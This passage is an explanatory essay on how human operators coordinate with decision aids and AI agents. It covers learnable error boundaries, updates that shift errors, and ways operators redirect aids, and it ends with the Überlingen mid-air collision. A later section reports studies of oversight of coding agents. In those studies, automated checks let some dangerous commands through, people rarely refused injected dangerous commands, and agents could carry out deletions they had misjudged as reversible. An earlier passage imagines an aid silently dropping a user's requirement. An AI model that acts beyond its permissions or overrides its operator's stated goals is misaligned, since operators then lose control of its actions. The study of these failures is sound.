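The distinction is also useful for recommendations, although these experiments did not involve decision aids. Suppose a driver asks a navigation service for the fastest route to work. There is a traffic jam he has not heard about, so the service tells him to leave the motorway two junctions early. The instruction is unpredictable to him, and it is also illegible, because he cannot tell whether the service is avoiding traffic, has lost its position signal or is heading for the wrong address.

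A robot's hand can reveal its goal only by taking a longer path, whereas the service can announce, "Leaving the motorway to avoid a 20-minute delay." The announcement takes a few seconds to hear and doesn't lengthen the journey. The weight given to early information suggests that the service should give its reason before the turn, while the driver can still decide not to take it.

An operator needs to be able to predict the rules an aid follows, but not every recommendation it makes. If he could foresee every recommendation, the aid would save him effort but never contribute anything new. A driver, for example, benefits most from a navigation service when it has information about a jam that he lacks. But he needs to be able to predict that it will look for the fastest route, avoid toll roads if he has excluded them, and announce each turn before he reaches it.

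### Learning where the aid is wrong

An operator can know the rule an aid follows without knowing when the aid will apply it badly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong. An operator who has learned this boundary can accept the good advice and override the bad, but one who is mistaken about it will accept some bad advice, reject some good advice, or both.

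One study of how people learn an error boundary used a game in which players inspect objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommends labelling each object "defective" or "not defective". The player can accept the recommendation or press a button that computes the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. If Marvin is right 80 per cent of the time, a player who always accepts breaks even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). The true labels are random, so players cannot learn to do the task themselves and can make money only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

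Most players improved with practice. One worked with a version of Marvin that failed on small circles of any colour. This player first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. After another mistake with a red one, the player worked out that colour was irrelevant, and made few errors after about the 45th object.

Bansal and colleagues then varied the boundary, with 25 workers in each condition:

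- Players earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object (say, red squares and small circles) than when he failed on one.
- They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible explanations for each error.
- When Marvin failed on only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects inside the boundary, but never outside it, players took longer to learn but continued to improve.
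- When Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects inside the boundary and 15 per cent of those outside it, players hardly improved. Only about half of them made the best choice, even late in the game.

The last result is the most worrying for designers, since few real aids are perfect outside a well-defined set of hard cases. But the payment scheme may partly explain it. When Marvin made no errors outside the boundary, a player who accepted its advice there earned 4 cents each time. When 15 per cent of that advice was wrong, the average fell to 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players had much less to gain from learning the boundary. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, which may make learning look easier than it was.

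Unlike these players, a nurse has medical knowledge and may be able to guess that the aid will struggle with a patient who has an unusual condition. But the game gave players feedback after every choice, which real operators often lack. A driver who rejects a route rarely finds out whether it would have been faster, so he can go on distrusting good advice for years.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choose aids with simple and consistent error boundaries, even if those aids are slightly less accurate. For example, suppose one ward aid is right for 92 per cent of patients, with its errors scattered, and another is right for 90 per cent but makes nearly all its errors on patients with a pacemaker. If nurses can check those patients themselves, the second aid will probably produce better decisions. This would not be true if checking took too long, or if most patients on the ward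 had pacemakers.

A hospital could also tell nurses about the pacemaker problem instead of leaving them to discover it through harm to patients. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test how an aid performs on particular groups of cases and describe the results to its users. The descriptions can cover only problems that the developers have found, and each one adds to what users must remember.

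*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that people who won an online game more often with an AI partner had better estimates of what it could do. This supports the idea that knowing an aid's abilities matters, although winning may instead have improved their estimates. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that little research has compared different patterns of error, so designers should treat the results from Marvin as a starting point.

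### When an update moves the errors

An operator who has learned an aid's error boundary can lose the benefit of that knowledge when the developer improves the aid. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and continues to trust it for them.

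Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model got right)

Suppose a hospital tests an old and a new version of an aid on the same 100 cases. The old version is right on 80 and the new version on 90, but the new version is right on only 72 of the 80 cases the old one got right.

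| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The update introduces 8 errors in cases where the operator had learned to rely on the aid, even though the compatibility score, 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90, sounds good. If an operator knew the old error boundary perfectly, accepted the advice in the 80 good cases and correctly decided the other 20 herself, she and the aid would have got all 100 right. If she kept the same habits after the update, they would get 92 right, so joint performance would fall by 8 cases even though the aid had improved by 10. She would also do unnecessary work on the 18 cases that the new model has learned to handle.

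An operator who had learned nothing about the old boundary and accepted every answer would go from getting 80 cases right to getting 90 right. The update therefore does the most harm to the operators who had learned the most about the aid. They could do better than before if they learned the new boundary, since they would have to decide only 10 cases themselves, but they first need to know that the boundary has changed.

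A compatibility score also needs to be read alongside the new model's accuracy. A model that makes only 10 errors in 100 cases can get at most 10 of the old model's 80 correct cases wrong, so the lowest possible score here is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. A score of 0.90 is close to that minimum, and is what one would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated, because the new model would then get 90 per cent of the 80 cases right, or 72.

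Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with the Marvin game. Players inspected 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. Players earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than players whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to relearn when Marvin would be wrong. An operator who used the new version for years would have more time to recover the loss than the game allowed.

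They also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. Using records from three fields, they trained one model on 200 cases and its replacement on 5,000. The table gives the results for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The performance measure is the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well a model ranks cases by risk; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the model predicts | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
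|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an offender will commit another crime | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

In the hospital data, the better model got 60 per cent of the old model's correct cases wrong. Small neural networks had compatibility scores between 0.53 and 0.76. A model trained on 200 cases is an unusually weak starting point, so updates to a mature product might cause less disruption. Still, the results show that developers cannot assume a better model will get the old model's correct cases right.

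The remedy that Bansal and colleagues propose is to change what training penalises. Training normally minimises a loss *L*, which grows with the model's errors regardless of what the previous version did. They minimise

*L* + *λD*

where *D* is the same loss counted only for cases the old model got right, and *λ* sets how much extra weight those cases receive. Increasing *λ* at first made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could require a real sacrifice.

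The score counts all new errors equally, although some matter far more than others. If the 8 new errors in the invented case were all patients with kidney disease, the hospital could warn the nurses in one sentence. If they had nothing obvious in common, no warning would help much, and the hospital might reasonably ask for a more compatible version or keep the old one. The hospital should look at the 8 cases before deciding.

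### Aids that adapt to the operator

Some aids keep changing as they learn from each operator's choices. This can make them more useful but harder to predict. Designers cannot simply avoid adaptation, because a navigation service that recommended the same road in all traffic would be perfectly predictable but of little use. It helps to distinguish an aid that applies a constant rule to new conditions from one that changes the rule. A service that always looks for the fastest route changes its answer when the traffic changes, and the driver can still understand what it is doing.

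Suppose the ward aid warns nurses when a patient's breathing rate passes 24 breaths a minute. The night nurse dismisses several of these warnings as unnecessary, and the aid raises its threshold to 28. The day nurse arrives, sees no warnings and concludes that no patient is above 24, although one is at 26. The new threshold suited the night nurse, but it changed what the absence of a warning meant for everyone who used the aid after her.

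Adaptation may also discourage operators from learning. In the 2004 list of ten challenges, Klein, Woods and others warned that the more a system adapts to its operators, the more reluctant they may be to adapt to it, because its changes confuse them. They did not test this experimentally, but the Marvin game suggests how it could happen. The player who worked out the small circles needed about 45 objects. If Marvin had changed his error boundary every 30 objects, that effort would have been wasted, and always computing the answer would have been a sensible choice.

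However, personalisation can be used to protect what operators have learned. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the work on compatible updates by giving more weight to the cases that matter to each user. Choosing among eight versions of the method for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7 per cent on average, but the gains varied widely, and some versions made the trade-off worse. The "users" in these tests also seem to have been groups of records, with labels such as "husband" and "unmarried", rather than people who had used an aid.

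A reasonable design would let the ward aid adapt freely in things nobody relies on, such as which chart appears first. The aid would propose a new warning threshold instead of adopting one, show the old and new values together, and make the change only at a handover, when both nurses can see it. Policies that bound the aid's behaviour could also prevent the threshold from drifting too far. These measures slow adaptation, which is a drawback if the original threshold was bad.

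### What people expect of language models

Language models' error boundaries are harder to learn because people use the models for many different tasks. Operators can't try a model on every task, so they have to judge from a few successes and failures where else it will do well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They collected 19,000 examples of these judgements across 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks.

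People generalised in consistent ways that a computer program could learn to predict, but the models did not always perform as people expected. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people chose to give them.

A stronger model can be less useful than a weaker one if people are worse at predicting which tasks it will get wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak model can do 60 of 100 tasks and a strong one can do 80. People see the weak model fail on simple questions and use it for only 50 tasks, of which it gets 48 right and 2 wrong. They see the strong model solve difficult problems and use it for 90, of which it gets 76 right and 14 wrong. If each success earns 1 point and each mistake loses 1, the strong model scores higher, by 62 points to 46. If each mistake loses 4, the weak model scores higher,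 by 40 to 20.

People may misjudge a model's other abilities from the ones they have seen, because they expect its abilities to go together as a person's do. Klein and colleagues note that people often predict what others will do by assuming that others see events and react to them as they would themselves. This is reasonable between people with similar training. Someone who can explain a difficult proof can almost certainly count the items in a list, but an operator should not assume this of a model. Newer models make fewer errors than GPT-4, but whether this improves joint performance depends partly on how many more tasks people give them and whether people can tell which ones to check.

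A further difficulty is that a language model may give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks each piece of text at random from a set of likely continuations. Rewording the question can also change the answer. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 kept changing its descriptions of baskets even after its partner had understood them.

Such variation looks to an operator like the scattered errors that Marvin's players could not learn. Bansal and colleagues explain that errors can seem random when cases that look the same to the person differ for the model. Differences in wording are a likely example. A nurse who types "short of breath" one day and "breathless" the next considers them the same question, but the model receives two different inputs.

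Accuracy figures do not show whether an aid's errors are predictable. Suppose two models each answer 10 questions, 50 times per question, in various wordings. The first is always right on 8 questions and always wrong on the other 2. The second is right 40 times out of 50 on every question. Both are 80 per cent accurate, but only the first has an error boundary that an operator could learn.

Repeating a question helps with the inconsistent model. If its errors are independent, the majority of three answers will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Repetition does not help with the consistent model and may mislead the operator, because the model will give the same wrong answer to 2 of the 10 questions however often it is asked. Agreement between repeated answers therefore shows only that the model is consistent.

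Random variation also affects the compatibility score. If the inconsistent model were tested twice without any update, it would repeat only about 80 per cent of its earlier successes, for a score of 0.80. A hospital that compared one run of an old version with one run of a new version could blame the update for errors caused by this variation. It should first run the old version several times on the same cases, in the different wordings that nurses use, to find out how much its answers vary without an update.

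## Giving the operator ways to redirect the aid

An operator may see that an aid is about to make a mistake and still be unable to do much about it. Any machine that acts by itself should have an off switch, because the operator can use it without knowing what has gone wrong. But an off switch is the weakest form of directability. A driver who switches off a navigation service because it missed one closed road loses its information about every other road, just when the route has become harder to find. Switching off the service also doesn't record the closure, so it will recommend the same road tomorrow.

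Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, cite a principle from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby that explains the weakness. If one player has ten possible moves and the other has only one, the outcomes vary as much as the first player's moves. Giving the other player a second move can cut that variety by up to half. Shattuck and Woods apply this to the freedom commanders leave their subordinates, but it also fits an operator whose only control is an off switch. The driver has the same two moves, turning the aid on or off, whether the road is closed, the destination has changed or the tank is empty.

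### What the operator can change

The table ranks five alternatives by how much of the aid's behaviour the operator can change at once. The examples are invented.

| What the operator changes | Example | Cost in time | What the operator must already see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects a recommendation | The driver ignores a turn | A moment, but again for every bad recommendation | The recommendation, and enough of the situation to judge it |
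| Corrects an input | The driver reports a closed road | A few seconds for each error | The information the aid is using, and where it is wrong |
| Edits one step | The driver moves part of the route to another road | Longer, because the driver must check that the rest still works | The steps to come, in order |
| Changes a constraint | The driver excludes toll roads | Perhaps a minute to set, then almost nothing | Which constraints apply, and what they rule out |
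| Changes the goal | The driver asks for the easiest route instead of the fastest | Usually the longest, because the whole plan may change | What the aid is trying to achieve, and what the new plan looks like |

A broader change usually takes longer to make but saves time later. If rejecting a toll road takes 5 seconds and finding the setting that excludes them takes 60, the setting saves time once it has replaced more than 12 rejections. But it also excludes toll roads when the driver is late for a flight and would gladly pay the toll.

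Correcting an input often saves the operator effort, because the aid can then redo everything that depends on it. In the Virtual Robotics Challenge, Johnson and colleagues used the position of a virtual hose to decide where the robot should stand and to plan its footsteps, so one correction could improve several actions when the operator dragged the virtual hose back into place. This works only when an input is wrong. If a navigation service has accurate traffic data but routes a driver along a road she dislikes, she may have to falsely report that the road is closed to get a different route.

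### Three versions of a script

The IHMC team learned how much these differences matter when it tried to automate part of the hose task. It recorded the robot's movements during a successful grasp and lift of the hose, then had the robot replay them as a script. The robot could not check its own grasp, and although the operator could, the script left no opportunity to do so. After what Johnson and colleagues call "many frustrating failures", the team abandoned this version.

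In the next version, the operator played the script one step at a time and could see each movement on the screen before the robot made it. The robot's hand hid the hose from its own camera, so the operator checked the grasp using a three-dimensional model of the scene and changed the viewing angle an average of 34 times per run during the contest. But the robot sometimes positioned its hand incorrectly, and when the operator saw that it was about to miss, the only remedy was to abandon the script and record a new one. The operator could now observe and predict the robot's movements, but could do little to direct them except stop the robot.

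The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the five hose runs of the contest, the team used an average of 10 scripts per run, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. The operator paused the scripts about nine times per run to check progress and made about seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time by trying again, making adjustments or using a different approach.

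Johnson and colleagues do not give failure counts for the earlier versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But a rough calculation shows why recovery mattered. If each script has a 16 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, only about 17 per cent of 10-script runs will have no failures (0.84<sup>10</sup>). A team that had to abandon the run after any failure would lose about five runs in six.

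### Recommendations that people can adjust

Being able to edit a recommendation also affects whether people use an aid at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied people's reluctance to use a forecasting method once they know it makes mistakes, even if it is better than their own judgement. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, given nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned a bonus for accurate forecasts.

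When participants had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose the model. In a second experiment, run online with 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, and about 70 per cent when they could. It made almost no difference whether the limit on adjustments was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles.

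A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the adjustments helped. After a first round of forecasts, participants chose a method for the second.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

The difference between limited adjustment and no adjustment could easily be due to chance. The people who chose each method may also have differed in ability, so the first round, in which Dietvorst and colleagues assigned the methods at random, is a fairer comparison. The unaltered model had the smallest average error in that round and was clearly better than free adjustment. Adjusting therefore did not make the model more accurate. The option to adjust improved results in the earlier experiments because more people chose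 to use the model when they could adjust it.

These participants had the same nine facts as the model, so they had little to add. Operators often have information that an aid lacks, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy in such cases. A driver facing a barrier needs to reject the route, and a control that let her alter it by 2 per cent would not help.

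The experiments also show that a control with almost no effect can make people more willing to rely on an aid, whether or not the aid is reliable. In the third experiment, 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unaltered in the second, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Higher acceptance of the aid is therefore poor evidence that a control works, and designers should judge the control by the errors it lets the operator correct.

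### Policies set in advance

An operator who sets a constraint in advance, such as "never call the response team without asking", has made a policy. With a policy, the operator doesn't have to decide each case, but the policy also applies to cases the operator never considered.

For example, users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, can write rules that let it run certain commands without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. Many had allowed it to run any Python program. This lets it do almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A user who only wanted to stop approving routine tests might not realise this.

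When an operator draws a rule too broadly, a prohibition is usually safer than a permission. An overly broad prohibition makes the agent stop unnecessarily and wastes some of the user's time, but an overly broad permission may let the agent do damage before anyone notices. Anthropic's automated check, for example, is designed never to approve sending code or passwords outside the user's systems, so a user who wants to do this must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

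### Communicating intent

No set of policies covers every situation. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study by Roth, Bennett and Woods of technicians using an expert system, a program that guided them through a problem. In 78 per cent of cases, the correct way to solve the problem departed from the planned procedure. Shattuck and Woods also cite research on nuclear power plants, which found that in such situations some operators kept following the rules when they needed to depart from them, while others departed from them without knowing enough to do so safely.

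One way to prepare people for such cases is to explain the purpose of a plan as well as its steps. The US Army calls this purpose the commander's intent. Shattuck and Woods tested how well explaining it works in four Army battalions. Each battalion commander and his staff wrote orders for an operation, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to him.

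The researchers then presented two surprises. In one, a company could not complete its mission but could still serve the battalion's larger purpose. In the other, a company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander described the response he expected, watched recordings of the company commanders' responses, and judged whether they matched his intent.

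They matched in 17 of 32 cases (53 per cent). But three of these matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misinterpreted the situation. In three others, the decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted them because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matches (34 per cent).

The successful company commanders worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement. Some kept to their assigned mission even when events nearby threatened its purpose, and a few would not act without more information. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* also reports that some commanders disagreed about the meaning of terms such as "delay".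 The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and the length of time made no apparent difference.

The study was small, and it measured agreement with the battalion commander, whose choice was not necessarily the best. It involved no machines, so it does not show how often an aid would misjudge an operator's intent. But these officers shared the same doctrine and had two weeks to prepare. If they often failed to act as their commander intended, an operator should not assume that one sentence about a task's purpose will be enough for an aid.

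The operator can check the aid beforehand by describing an unexpected event and asking what the aid would do. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) tested a way to measure whether people interpret a leader's intent in the same way. They had people in a simulated law enforcement task rank possible courses of action, and used the correlation between the rankings as the measure.

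The same measure could compare an operator with an aid, but their rankings can correlate highly even when they disagree on the first choice, which matters most. Suppose a driver ranks four routes A, B, C, D. The rank correlation is 0.8 if a navigation service ranks them A, C, B, D, and also 0.8 if it ranks them B, A, C, D, although in the second case the service would choose a different route from the driver. A designer should therefore check the first choice separately.

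### Negotiating goals

The operator's requests sometimes conflict. Klein and colleagues criticise an earlier definition of coordination for leaving out how people resolve conflicts between goals.

Suppose a driver wants to arrive by nine and avoid tolls, but no route does both. A badly designed navigation service might drop one requirement without telling her, much as the cockpit software dropped the altitude limits. A better one would show her that avoiding tolls means arriving at 9.20 and let her choose which requirement to keep. It should do this before the last junction where she could take either route.

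Clancey would object that this isn't really negotiation, since the service has no project of its own to compromise. But an aid can be designed to serve someone else's goals as well as the operator's. A hospital might set the ward aid to discourage calls to the response team unless the patient's readings pass a threshold. If a nurse wants to call because the patient looks wrong to her, her disagreement is with the hospital. The aid cannot resolve that disagreement, but it can show her that the threshold is hospital policy and how to override it.

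### When the aid directs the operator

Directability applies when the aid directs the operator as well as when the operator directs the aid. A car that warns its driver to brake is directing the driver, so its warnings should meet the same standard as the driver's controls. The driver should be able to see what a warning is about, reject it, and correct the information behind it. The aid should also be able to distinguish rejection from inattention. If a nurse does nothing after a warning, the aid cannot determine whether she disagreed with it or never heard it. A button marked "seen, no action needed" would distinguish the two cases, but it would require another press.

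An aid can direct the operator gently or forcefully. A lane-keeping system might show a symbol, vibrate the steering wheel or turn it. Turning the wheel has the same weakness as an off switch, because it overrides the driver without using what she knows. She may have left the lane deliberately to give a cyclist more room.

### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Much of the available data on how people direct AI agents comes from a developer studying its own product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

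Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It acknowledges that experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which would need more intervention. The number of interruptions does not measure what share of the agent's mistakes users caught.

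The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. This is an improvement on the chat models that Shaikh and colleagues tested, which rarely asked. However, Anthropic concedes that the agent may not have asked at the right moments.

Anthropic used its own model to sort the reasons for these stops. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and rarely to change the requirements (5 per cent). If these categories are accurate, programmers redirect the agent far more often by adding context or correcting it than by changing what they want. People in other fields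 may differ, since programmers can test an agent's work more easily than most people can.

### Approval before action and veto after announcement

An aid can wait for the operator's approval before it acts, or it can announce what it will do and go ahead unless the operator vetoes it. Any added safety from requiring approval depends on the operator reading each request.

Users of Claude Code approved 97 per cent of its requests to run commands. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless, and Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

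Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so also requiring a person's approval would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests wear people down, but points out that the check still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

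Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. This suggests that people are more willing to redirect an agent at the planning stage, when a single change can affect many later actions. It does not show that they detect more errors in plans, because someone can reject a plan just to refine it.

A veto spares the operator from answering every request, but the aid then treats silence as consent. The same inference causes the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, because an operator who has left the room is as silent as one who agrees. If the operator is absent, the action goes ahead unchecked, whereas requiring approval would delay it.

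The choice therefore depends on which of these failures would do more harm. Let *w* be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, *H* the harm it would then do, and *D* the harm of delaying an action that is right. If the operator does not respond, approval is safer when

*w* × *H* > (1 − *w*) × *D*

Suppose the ward aid could call the response team itself. Only about 15 per cent of its warnings are genuine, so *w* is 0.85. If a needless call does 5 units of harm and a delay in responding to a genuine emergency does 20, the expected harm is 4.25 units with a veto and 3 with approval, so the aid should wait for the nurse's approval. If half its warnings were genuine, the figures would be 2.5 and 10, and a veto would be safer. The calculation assumes that the nurse is equally likely to miss either kind of message and decides correctly when she does respond. Anthropic's experiment suggests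 that she might not always decide correctly if she has to approve dozens of requests a day.

A designer can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking only about those would mean about 8 requests per 1,000 actions, so the operator could give each one more attention. But the estimate relies on a model to judge which actions are irreversible, and an agent that makes the same judgement will not ask before a permanent deletion it has misclassified as reversible.

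## Coordinating when there are only seconds to act

Approval and veto both require the operator to have time to read a message and decide what to do. A nurse may have a minute, but a pilot or driver may have less than 20 seconds between when the aid first detects trouble and the last moment when action would help, and must coordinate with the aid in that time.

### Why demands rise as time runs out

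*How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) explains the escalation principle, which holds that trouble increases the need to coordinate. A fault disturbs whatever is connected to the faulty part, and each disturbance changes the data on the displays and may set off more alarms. The people in charge then have more to watch, more possible explanations to consider and more plans to revise. They also have more people to talk to, because others may have knowledge they need or may find their own work affected.

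Their example is a leak during a space shuttle launch. Several minutes into the ascent, a controller on the ground noticed an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit. The first question was whether to abort. The controllers responsible for the mechanical systems quickly calculated that the leak was below the predetermined abort limit and let the ascent continue. They then had to tell the flight director and the rest of the team, and plan how to learn more about the leak while protecting the equipment. The team changed the order in which the astronauts would shut down the power units. Later, other controllers and the engineers who had designed the units wanted more information, and the teams held a series of meetings about docking with the Mir space station and returning to Earth.

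The most urgent decision in this case needed the least discussion. Woods and Patterson attribute its speed partly to the clear symptoms and the danger to the astronauts, but the controllers also had a number to compare the leak against.

Woods and Patterson use Wiener's term "clumsy automation" for machines that help most when people have little to do and add work when they are busiest. Suppose a flight computer saves a crew 60 minutes of work over a long flight but adds 2 minutes of typing in the last 10 minutes before landing. If the crew already had 9 minutes of work to do in those 10, they are now a minute short, even though their total workload is much lower. Designers therefore need to know when the work has to be done as well as how much of it there is.

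Early expert systems typically worked out a diagnosis and then explained it all at once. By then, the operator might be testing another diagnosis, dealing with a new fault or checking whether a repair had worked. Comparing the explanation with the other displays was an extra task, and operators could miss new events while they did it. Many ignored the system. Woods and Patterson point out that people solving a problem together give their reasons as they go, which spreads out the effort of understanding them.

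Designers can easily overlook such trouble because most cases are routine and the machine handles them smoothly. Operators also work around a clumsy machine, such as by abandoning it when they are busy, which hides evidence that it does not fit the work. Woods and Patterson base their account on observations of real and simulated incidents in several fields. They offer it as only a partial explanation of why technology so often adds to people's work.

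Their account suggests that two of the four coordination costs grow. Communication takes more work because more people need more information. Diagnosis takes more work because a single fault now has many symptoms, and the operator must separate its effects from those of the attempts to correct it. The other two, synchronization and redirection, may take no longer than before, but they use up a larger share of the remaining time. A 6-second correction takes a tenth of the available time when a minute is left, and more than half when 10 seconds are left.

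### A budget of 20 seconds

In an invented example, a driver is approaching a point where the motorway splits into three branches, and she plans to take the middle one. Twenty seconds before she must choose her lane, the navigation service detects a crash on that branch and recommends the left one instead.

| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The service confirms the crash from a second source | 3 | 17 |
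| The driver notices the message | 3 | 14 |
| The driver interprets it and decides | 8 | 6 |
| The driver changes lane | 3 | 3 |

The remaining 3 seconds are enough only if the recommendation is right. Suppose the driver has just seen a sign that the left branch is closed. She needs 6 seconds to reject the recommendation and get another, which brings the total to 23 seconds, so she misses the turn.

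The driver could save time by spending less than 8 seconds on interpretation, but that is when she would remember the sign. So under pressure, she is likely to cut the one step that protects her from a wrong recommendation.

The designer has better ways to save time. The service could send its message immediately and confirm the crash while the driver is noticing the message, which would save 3 seconds. The driver could also tell the service before setting off which roads she is willing to use. If already knowing the alternatives lets her interpret a recommendation in only 3 seconds, that would save another 5.

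| Design | Total if the recommendation is right | Total if she has to redirect it | Seconds left after redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm first, then signal | 17 | 23 | −3 |
| Signal at once | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| Confirm first, with limits agreed beforehand | 12 | 18 | 2 |
| Signal at once, with limits agreed beforehand | 9 | 15 | 5 |

Each change has a drawback. If half of the service's first detections turn out to be nothing, half of its early messages will be false alarms. The driver may then learn to wait for confirmation before she reacts, which would bring back the 3-second delay. Limits agreed beforehand may no longer suit her when they apply.

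The budget also uses a fixed time for each step. If the driver needs 12 seconds instead of 8 to interpret the message, the total rises to 21 seconds, and the first design fails even when the recommendation is right. Designers should therefore allow for a slow response rather than an average one.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two pilots near the German town of Überlingen. All 71 people died. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet, and a single air traffic controller in Zurich was directing them.

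Both aircraft carried TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby traffic. If two equipped aircraft are in danger of colliding, it advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend, in a message that takes almost 8 seconds |
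| 36 | The Tupolev crew begin to descend. TCAS advises them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing pilot switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out the advice to climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft |
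| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent to the controller, who does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide |

The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. But the BFU concluded that his instruction to the Tupolev to descend would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also intervened. Controllers did not receive TCAS advisories, so he could not know that the Boeing crew had received one to descend as well. He saw the Tupolev begin its descent, believed he had solved the problem, and turned to an Airbus calling him on another frequency.

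The controller could learn of the advice only by radio. The Boeing's copilot had left his seat for the lavatory, and the crew did not report their descent until 23 seconds after the advice. The Airbus crew were talking at the same time. The controller's radar could not have shown him the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision. The BFU doubts that he could then have worked out an instruction that would reliably have separated the aircraft.

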